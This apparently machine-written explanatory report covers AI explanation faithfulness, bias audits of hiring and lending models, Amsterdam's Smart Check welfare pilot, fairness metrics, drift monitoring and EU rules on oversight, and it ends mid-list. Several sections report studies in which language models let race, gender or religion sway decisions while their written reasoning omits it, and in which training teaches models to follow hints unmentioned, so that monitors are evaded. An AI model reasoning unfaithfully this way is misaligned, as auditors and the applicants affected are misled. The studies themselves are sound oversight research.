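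A minimal counterfactual is the smallest change to a case that would reverse a model's decision. Search software can find one by running the model repeatedly, but a language model asked to explain its own decision usually can't. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, which predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease and then described a change meant to reverse each prediction. On the income data, 97% of the changes worked when the researchers ran the model on the altered case, but they were often larger than necessary. For house prices, the model o3 often gave the biggest house the data allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, only 36% of the changes on the income data worked.

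### Attribution, features and circuits in language models

For a language model, attribution methods score the words of the prompt, often by removing words and recording how the output changes. A text with gaps may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the change in output partly reflects the unfamiliar input rather than the importance of the missing words. Madsen and colleagues avoided this problem in Steerling-8B, which learned to handle masked words during training.

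Researchers with white-box access can also study the model's internals. A probe can test whether the activations contain some piece of information, such as an applicant's gender. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then try to name the features. In circuit analysis, they trace how components in one layer affect those in later layers, to try to describe a computation step by step.

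These methods can find patterns that the model doesn't use. As Madsen and colleagues note, a probe shows only that information can be read from the activations, and a feature may help to rebuild an activation without affecting the output. A stronger test is to alter the feature inside the model and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

### A hiring bias that the written reasons left out

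Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied that kind of test to hiring. They gave language models real CVs, changing the names to signal race or gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included a warning against discrimination. With little context, the models treated the groups almost equally. When they added details such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

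Some of the models gave reasons before deciding, and none of the reasons mentioned race or gender. The researchers looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which had been trained to reason at length before answering. For 63 CVs, its decision changed when only the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never acknowledged the signal.

The researchers then edited the activations of four open models:

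1. They ran the model on invented scenarios with different demographic signals and averaged the activations for each group, layer by layer.
2. They took the difference between two groups' averages, scaled it, and used it as a direction $u$ that represents race or gender in that layer.
3. They computed $b$, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$.
4. While the model read a CV, they moved every activation $v$ to that midpoint, for race and for gender:

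$v' = v - (u\cdot v - b)\,u$

The edit leaves the rest of the activation as it was. It reduced the gaps to under 2.5 percentage points in every setting and usually to under one. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The edit also worked when the only signal of race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni group. The researchers had found the directions in separate data, so this suggests that the models inferred race from the college.

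This is much better evidence about what influenced the decisions than anything in the written reasons. But the study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most of the scenarios had no detailed job description. The edit requires access to the model's weights, so a lender or employer that uses a vendor's closed model can't apply it. The edit also doesn't explain why a particular candidate was turned down.

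An auditor with black-box access can still look for influences that the reasoning omits. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model proposes facts that might affect the decision, and software writes two versions of each application that differ in one such fact. The method reports a fact if changing it shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount but the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

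On 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the file gave a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of responses, the same debt-to-income ratio was a decisive problem in the refusal and a minor one in the approval. Two Gemma models favoured applicants with better English by 3.5 and 4.8 points, also mostly without citing it. The researchers tested their method for detecting unmentioned influences by planting biases in a model, and the method found 85% of the biases they had told the model to hide. The method can't find an influence that nobody proposes. An influence that goes unmentioned also isn't necessarily unfair.

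### How often written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

To measure these omissions more generally, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question with a hint that points to one answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mention such hints significantly more often than other models. Even so, in a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint only 25% and 39% of the time, respectively.

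Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It also varied with the classification method, by up to 12.9 percentage points across three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an applicant who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

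*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested whether models can hide the influence of a hint that takes computation to use. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were given science questions that each could normally answer. Simple hints stated a wrong answer in the text around the question, while hard hints gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it. GPT-5.5 followed simple hints without mentioning them 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answers with no hint. For hard hints, the difference was 5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed hard hints too, but almost always disclosed doing so.

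The likely explanation is that a model has to write out any calculation it can't do internally, and a reader can then see it. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that models may instead be less likely to follow a hint when they have to work through it openly. Under either explanation, the result gives little reassurance about hiring or lending. Noticing a name or a religion takes no calculation, so those influences resemble the simple hints.

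Training can make the omissions worse. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model learned arithmetic from problems with hints, and 75% of the hints were correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, taught it to follow the hints while rarely mentioning them. Four changes to the training made the model mention the hints much more often. An auditor therefore can't assume that a disclosure rate measured on one version of a model holds for the next.

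### What a partial explanation is worth to an auditor

An explanation can leave things out and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much it helps someone predict what a model will do in a similar case. A second model, the predictor, sees a case and the first model's answer, and guesses its answer to a case that differs in one or two facts. It guesses once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

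$\text{gain} = \dfrac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$

where $A$ is the predictor's accuracy. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 out of a possible 30 points, or 33%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them about health, income or business, the gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about itself that an outsider could not have guessed. But 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men despite that explanation. The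 predictors were also language models, so the gain could differ for a human auditor.

Explanations may create false confidence because people conclude that a factor had no effect when the explanation shows no sign of it. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain patient eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. The rules may have had no effect, but the values could not establish that. Someone who checked Claude Sonnet 4's hiring decisions by reading its reasoning on the 63 CVs would have found no sign of a bias that changed every one of those decisions. Operators can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

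Explanations are therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If an explanation cites a missed payment, an auditor can rerun the case without it and ask the credit bureau whether the missed payment was really the applicant's. But an explanation that doesn't mention religion is almost no evidence that religion played no part in the decision. Rerunning the case once with only the religion changed won't settle the question either, because a gap of 3.7 percentage points shows up only across many paired applications.

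## Measuring bias and unintended effects in use

Paired applications show how a model responds when one fact changes, but not how often it is wrong about the people it scores or whether its errors fall more heavily on some groups. Measuring that requires comparing the model's outputs with what later proved to be true. Amsterdam did this at several stages for a welfare model called Smart Check and gave journalists the results, including unfavorable ones.

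### Smart Check and its first bias test

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each new welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over this screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint story by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

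The model was an explainable boosting machine, whose curves anyone can plot and read. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. The software flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two problems with these data. Caseworkers had judged which cases were "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare.

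A model trained on such data scores ordinary applicants too high. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating, but only 7% of applications in the real population are. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Multiplying these odds by 7/93 adjusts them to the real population and gives a probability of about 9%. To flag only applications with a true probability above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

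For the first bias test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which operators rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

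### Four ways to count wrong flags

"More likely to be wrongly flagged" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model from the numbers of true positives (TP, rightly flagged), false positives (FP, wrongly flagged), true negatives (TN, rightly left alone) and false negatives (FN, missed):

| Measure | Formula | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
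| False discovery rate: share of flags that are wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | FP / everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among people who should not be | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

A model has statistical parity if it flags the two groups at equal rates. The other three measures all concern wrong flags, but their results differ for the same model. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged as measured by false positive share, and 70% more likely as measured by false positive rate. However, a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was 16% less likely to be wrong, as measured by false discovery rate.

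The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because an operator only has to check the people the model flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, the operator also has to know how many of the people it did not flag had done nothing wrong.

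### Base rates and the impossibility theorem

The table also lets us calculate the base rate in each group, which is the share of applications labelled investigation worthy. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of people who should not be flagged. For non-Dutch applicants that share is 17.68/43.88, or about 40%, so the base rate is about 60%. For Dutch applicants it is 13.70/25.86, or about 53%, so the base rate is about 47%. Rates this high can't describe ordinary applicants if caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The rates also depend on the caseworkers' labels, so if caseworkers wrongly labelled non-Dutch applicants as investigation worthy more often, some of the 13-point difference is their error.

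The city's choice of standard has a drawback because the base rates differ between the groups. Suppose the model wrongly flags 14% of all applicants in each group, which satisfies the standard. The false positive rate, meaning the share of people flagged among those who should not be, is then 14/40, or 35%, for non-Dutch applicants and 14/53, or 26%, for Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in the application would still be more likely to be investigated than a Dutch one.

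A single identity links these quantities. Write $p$ for the base rate, FDR for the false discovery rate, FPR for the false positive rate, and TPR for the true positive rate, which is the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model flags. In a group of $N$ people there are $\text{TPR}\cdot p N$ true positives and $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)N$ false positives. Dividing the second by the first gives the ratio of wrong to right flags, which is also $\text{FDR}/(1-\text{FDR})$. Rearranged:

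$\text{FPR} = \dfrac{p}{1-p}\cdot\dfrac{\text{FDR}}{1-\text{FDR}}\cdot\text{TPR}$

Smart Check found about 59% of the investigation-worthy applications from non-Dutch applicants and 44% of those from Dutch applicants. For the non-Dutch group, the right-hand side is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or 0.44, as in the table.

By the impossibility theorem, the false discovery rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate cannot all be equal across two groups if the groups have different base rates and the model makes both right and wrong flags in each. This follows from the identity because, when its last two factors are the same for both groups, the first factor makes the false positive rates differ. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived this result in 2016 during the dispute over COMPAS, and it explains why ProPublica and the tool's developer could both be right.

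The theorem rules out equality on all three measures at once, but every gap can still shrink. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorem when it writes that an attempt to reduce bias by one definition will always increase it by another. Suppose a better model flagged 80% of the applications that warranted investigation in both groups, and had false positive rates of 20% for non-Dutch and 15% for Dutch applicants. With the same base rates, the gap in flagging would fall from 18.5 percentage points to about 10, and the gap in the false discovery rate from 6.3 to 3.2. The gap in the false positive rate would fall from 18 to 5, and the gap in the false positive share from 4 to almost nothing.

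Such a model may not have been possible with Amsterdam's data. An operator who can't make the model more accurate, and can only adjust weights or thresholds, will usually have to accept a larger gap on one measure to reduce the gap on another. Better features or labels could reduce this tradeoff, because it comes from the limited information available.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applicants who had not deserved investigation.

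In the textbook version of this technique, a case's weight is its group's share of all cases times its label's share, divided by the share of cases with both. If two equally large groups have base rates of 60% and 47%, cases worth investigating get weights of 0.89 in the first group and 1.14 in the second, and the other cases get 1.16 and 0.88. Both groups then have a base rate of 53.5% in the weighted data, so the trained model is less likely to treat features common in one group as signs of risk.

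This worked on the city's chosen measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that gap widened too. The city had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis; Lighthouse Reports found this gap.

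The reweighted model then screened nearly 1,600 applications in a live pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry on the model in its public Algorithm Register, gives April to July. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were right about as often as theirs. But the bias had reversed: the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

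The low threshold can explain the excess flags, and Lighthouse Reports considers it easy to fix. Nobody has explained the reversal, though chance may have contributed. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. A model that treated them identically would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If the error rates were higher, the same relative difference would be less likely to arise by chance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test for another 12 months or so, but the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating.

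In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The decision would have been reasonable even without the bias, because the model had failed at its main purpose of helping the city investigate fewer people more accurately. The city went back to using caseworkers, although its own test had found their screening biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that going back to caseworkers was also a choice. The city has promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

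The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still includes the claims made before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. Someone who relied only on this public record would learn that the city withdrew the model, but not that it failed.

### How outsiders checked the city's figures

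Amsterdam gave the journalists its code, its documentation and several versions of the model, but European data protection law barred it from sharing individual applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead wrote tests that city officials ran on the real data, returning only totals. The totals covered eight demographic splits in three datasets (training and test, first bias test, and pilot), before and after reweighting.

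This gave outsiders far more than black-box access without exposing anyone's file. But they had to trust the city, which could have altered the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, and the results largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports. However, when the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce its division of the data into training and test cases. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the conclusions were the same.

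Without the original split, nobody can confirm that the test cases were kept out of the model's training data. The city could have checked this in minutes if it had saved a list of case numbers or the seed its software used to draw the split.

### Drift and alarms

Smart Check met a population unlike its training data on its first day. Most models start closer to reality and move away from it gradually. A common measure of change in the cases is the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each band of scores at two times:

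$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\dfrac{a_i}{e_i}$

where $e_i$ is the share in band $i$ at validation and $a_i$ is the share now. Here is an invented month for the three-feature loan model:

| Probability of default | At validation | This month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| 10% to 20% | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| Over 20% | 25% | 35% | 0.034 |

The index is 0.06. By a rule of thumb in credit scoring, values under 0.1 need no action and values over 0.25 signal a major change. But because the lender refuses everyone over 20%, refusals have risen from 25% to 35% of applicants without setting off an alarm. The rule of thumb also ignores sample size. With ten bands and only 100 new applicants, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09. An operator should also set alarms on quantities that matter to people, such as the refusal rate in each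 group.

The index can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to outcomes. In a recession, applicants may look the same on paper but default more often. The lender has to compare predictions with results to detect this. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 10% probability of default, about 100 should default, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If 130 default, the model almost certainly underestimates the risk.

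Repeating a test produces false alarms. A lender that tests one gap every month at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing is wrong. If it tests eight groups every month, it should expect about five false alarms a year. Staff who have investigated several of them and found nothing may ignore the next alarm. The lender could divide the 5% by the 96 tests and use a significance level of about 0.0005, but then it would miss many real changes.

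Cumulative methods avoid some of this trade-off, because a small problem that persists adds up while random variation tends to cancel out. One of them, known as CUSUM, keeps a running total:

$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$

Here $x_t$ is this month's gap between two groups, and $k$ is an allowance for gaps too small to matter. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a limit. With an allowance of 1 percentage point and a limit of 5, a steady gap of 2 points triggers the alarm after five months, even though no single month's gap is alarming. The limit has to suit the data. If one group is small and the monthly gap often jumps by several points, a limit of 5 will also produce false alarms.

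### Outcomes that arrive late or never

All these checks on errors require known outcomes. A borrower may take a year or more to default, so a lender that waits for defaults will discover its mistakes late. It can watch early signs such as a missed first payment, but the link between these signs and default may differ between groups. The lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

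Welfare agencies have the same problem in reverse, since they investigate the people they flag and learn little about the rest. In Smart Check's first bias test, experts re-examined only the flagged applications. For the others, the city counted the model as right whenever a caseworker had also seen no need to investigate, even if both had missed an error.

An agency that retrains a model on such records can create a false difference between groups. Suppose two districts have 1,000 claims each, and 10% of the claims in each contain an error. The agency checks 300 randomly chosen claims in the first district and 200 in the second, and finds 30 and 20 errors. If it treats every unchecked claim as correct, the error rate appears to be 3% in the first district and 2% in the second. The next year it sends more inspectors to the first district because it appears riskier, checks 400 claims there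 and 100 in the second, and finds 40 and 10 errors. The first district now appears four times as risky, although claimants' behavior hasn't changed in either district.

The agency could avoid this mistake by dividing errors by the number of claims checked, which gives 10% in both districts. That stops working once a model selects which claims to check within each district, because the checked claims are no longer typical. The usual remedy is to also check a random sample of claims, including ones the model would not select.

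Random checks are a heavy burden, mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that advised Amsterdam, put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. At that rate, a random sample of 400 applications would include about 12 fraudulent ones, and the other 388 people would be investigated for the sake of the statistics. Twelve cases would be enough to roughly estimate the overall rate, but far too few to compare groups.

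*Automating Suspicion* (2026), a report that rejects risk profiling as inherently discriminatory, disputes that random samples can serve as ground truth for risk profiles. Its wariness is justified, because although random selection removes the bias in who gets checked, an investigator still decides what counts as an error. That judgement was one of the weak points in Amsterdam's training data. Two investigators could label the same files without seeing each other's answers or the applicant's name, which would at least show how much the label depends on who assigns it. Still, random checks are the only direct way to learn about the people a model never flags, and an agency can reduce the burden by starting with the paperwork it already holds.

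### Harms that group averages miss

Error rates can be equal across large groups while differing widely between the smaller groups within them. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of migrant women, 10% of migrant men, 10% of Dutch women and 20% of Dutch men, and the four groups are equally large. The rate is then 15% for women, men, migrants and Dutch people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, warned the city that reweighting by nationality could leave this kind of bias in place. The journalists received totals for only one characteristic at a time, so they could not determine whether it had. Each further split also leaves fewer cases in each group, and the estimates soon become too uncertain to use.

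A false positive also counts as one error whatever happens to the person afterwards. An investigation can delay money that the applicant needs for rent. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, and Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people". Two groups with the same share of false positives can bear very unequal burdens if investigators clear one group in a week and the other in six weeks. To detect this difference, the city would have to record how long payments stopped, how many home visits took place and how many decisions it reversed on appeal.

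People may also change their behaviour in response to a model. The number of addresses on file affected an applicant's score, so someone who knew this might put off registering a move. The feature would then mean something different from what it meant in the training data. Others who are entitled to help might decide against applying because they fear an investigation. The four measures leave them out, since the model never scored them. A fall in applications from one neighbourhood after launch would be a warning sign, though changes in rents or jobs might explain it equally well. De Zwart asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not claimed it.

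### Monitoring in hospitals

Hospitals have particular reason to watch for drift, because their patients, equipment and treatment guidelines keep changing. A model's performance can worsen for one group of patients while the average barely changes. Rebocho, Marques and colleagues (2026) call this fairness drift in *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*. They reviewed 66 documents on fair AI in healthcare, 20 of which dealt with continuous monitoring. They found that developers still make limited use of fairness testing, and that no formal requirement sets how often deployed systems should be audited. They also cite a survey of the World Health Organization's European region, in which only 54% of member states reported having an agency responsible for assessing and approving AI systems in health.

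Most of this literature consists of advice. In *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Palama, Kadiri and colleagues (2026) observe that most oversight still ends with validation before launch or isolated technical tests. They propose that technical staff measure the gaps between groups and that a clinical body decide how to respond, with agreed thresholds and a set procedure for escalating alarms to someone who can suspend the model. When fairness measures conflict, they would choose the one that minimises clinical harm. For a model that detects cancer, this would probably mean prioritising fewer missed cases over fewer false alarms. The proposal is sensible, but they derived it from other publications and did not test it in a hospital. The evidence is therefore fairly clear about what experts want hospitals to do, but much less clear about what hospitals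 do or whether it protects patients.

### What EU law requires

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a post-market monitoring system proportionate to the risks. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether it still complies with the Act. The data may come from deployers. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could catch a fault like the confusion between net and gross pay in the lender's chain of software. A bank can build the monitoring into the internal controls that financial law already requires.

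The article specifies no measure of bias, alarm threshold or testing interval. The provider sets these out in a monitoring plan, part of the system's technical documentation. The Commission originally had the power to impose a binding template for the plan. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk duties, removed that power and requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the duties begin for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring.

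To measure bias against an ethnic or religious group, an operator has to know who belongs to it, but EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and religion. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends the exception to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the extension creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have such a duty under a different article, but deployers can choose not to use the data to check for bias.

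Under this narrow exception, the operator must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data it uses, protect them with measures such as pseudonymisation, and record why it needed them. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for similar limits in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Two of the conditions make monitoring harder. Other parties cannot receive or access the data, so an outside auditor may have to work as the journalists did in Amsterdam, by sending tests for the operator to run. The operator must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Smart Check's bias reappeared after a correction that had seemed to work. An operator that deleted its data on ethnic origin after such a correction would have to justify and repeat the collection before it could notice a reversal.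 Perhaps regulators will accept that a bias is not "corrected" until the model has run in practice for a while, but this isn't in the text.

Even with good data, an operator may not know which gaps between groups are illegal. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch research report, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far quantitative methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination. The draft European standard prEN 18283 may help with the technical side. It is meant to cover how organisations assess and treat bias from data or design choices. The German standards body DIN dates the current draft to November 2026 on its page *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). According to *Standardised bias?*, earlier European documents on the subject were only technical recommendations or specifications, so this would be the first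 full standard.

The draft standard prEN 18283 may be published with known faults. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, decided as an emergency measure that AI standards can skip the final vote if the preceding public enquiry goes well, and that comments from the enquiry will be held over for the next version. If prEN 18283 takes that route, objections raised now will not change the first edition.

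The draft's scope covers bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the detailed requirements follow that wording closely, an organisation might meet the standard by testing only for the biases it has thought to list. Amsterdam's list, for example, included nationality, which the city spent months on, but not parenthood.

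## Human oversight and when it works

An organisation that tests only for the biases it has listed depends on its staff to notice the others. The AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. An overseer can fail to meet this standard by changing nothing or by replacing right decisions with wrong ones.

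### Three forms of oversight

People use "human in the loop" to describe several different jobs. A loan officer may have to approve each decision before it takes effect, or she may watch decisions as the system makes them and step in when something looks wrong. A manager may instead review monthly totals, without opening individual applications, and set limits, such as a refusal rate at which the system must stop.

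| Form | What the overseer can notice | What the overseer will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | A payslip that contradicts the model's input, a circumstance the model has no feature for | Gaps between groups, slow changes |
| Watching a stream | A sudden run of refusals, impossible values | Errors that look ordinary, slow changes |
| Reviewing totals and setting limits | Gaps between groups, drift, officers who override unusually often | A wrong fact in one person's file |

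A reviewer cannot see a pattern across a group by looking at a single case. If a lender approves 30% of applicants from one district and 35% from another, every refusal may still look reasonable by itself. Detecting that gap takes about 1,370 applications from each district, so an officer who handled 25 from each every day would need eleven weeks and an exact tally. She could spot bias in a single file only if it were explicit, for example if the screen showed that the model had lowered a score because of nationality.

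Totals also need interpretation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the promised minimum, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer or her supervisor still has to judge whether the result is unfair. EU non-discrimination law may give a different answer from the provider's rule, because courts have relied more on context than on statistics.

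### Article 14, item by item

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces the full text of Article 14, the AI Act's main provision on oversight. Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The second sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other safeguards. The third requires oversight measures to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider either builds these measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to carry out.

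The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Item | The overseer must be able to | Example for the loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that few borrowers in the training data were self-employed |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output | She checks the file before she accepts "refuse" |
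| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 27% describes a group of similar borrowers |
| (d) | Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | She can approve an applicant the model would refuse |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt automatic refusal letters and send the files to colleagues |

The fifth paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there.

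Most of this concerns one person and one output. Item (a) could cover the review of totals, but the article doesn't mention them. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) also criticise the Act for having no rules on oversight by the whole organisation or on how long oversight must last. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but sets no minimum for any of these. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

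### When an overseer reduces errors

Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them (5%) wrong. An overseer reviews every case and corrects 40% of the errors, which leaves 30. She also overturns 10% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 95. There are now 125 errors, two and a half times as many as without her review.

Write $e$ for the model's error rate, $c$ for the share of errors the overseer corrects, and $w$ for the share of right outputs she wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

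$e(1-c) + (1-e)w$

This is lower than $e$ only if $ec > (1-e)w$, or, rearranged,

$\dfrac{c}{w} > \dfrac{1-e}{e}$

| Model's error rate | Ratio $c/w$ must exceed | If she corrects 40% of errors, she must wrongly overturn less than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

Her ratio is 4, so her review would break even with a model that is wrong in 20% of cases and would add errors with any more accurate one. The more accurate the model, the better its overseer has to be at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Review reduces errors only if more than half of all overrides are right, an equivalent condition that is easier to check in practice. Only 20 of her 115 overrides were right, so her review added errors.

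The formula assumes a yes-or-no decision, so that overturning a wrong output always produces the right one, and it counts all errors equally. Suppose she reviews only benefit claims that a model has flagged. If she upholds a wrong flag, the result is a needless investigation, whereas overturning a correct one means missing an overpayment. If the agency considers a needless investigation five times as harmful as a missed overpayment, the required ratio at a 5% error rate falls from 19 to 3.8, which she just meets.

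Sending the reviewer fewer cases can help more than training her. Suppose 30 of the model's 50 errors are among the 100 cases where its confidence was lowest. If she reviews only those, and still corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 10% of the correct decisions, she removes 12 errors and adds 7, so the total falls from 50 to 45. This works only when the model's errors are concentrated among its low-confidence cases. Its confidence may be no lower when its input includes a missed payment that belongs to someone else, so she should also review a random sample of the remaining cases.

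Automation bias, in these terms, means that both rates are close to zero. An overseer who approves everything leaves the 50 errors in place, which is better than 125, but the organisation is paying for oversight that corrects nothing. Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice too often.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

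*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on how professionals use advice they are free to reject. The participants were 1,411 people who work in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany.

1. The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and could repay any amount or nothing.
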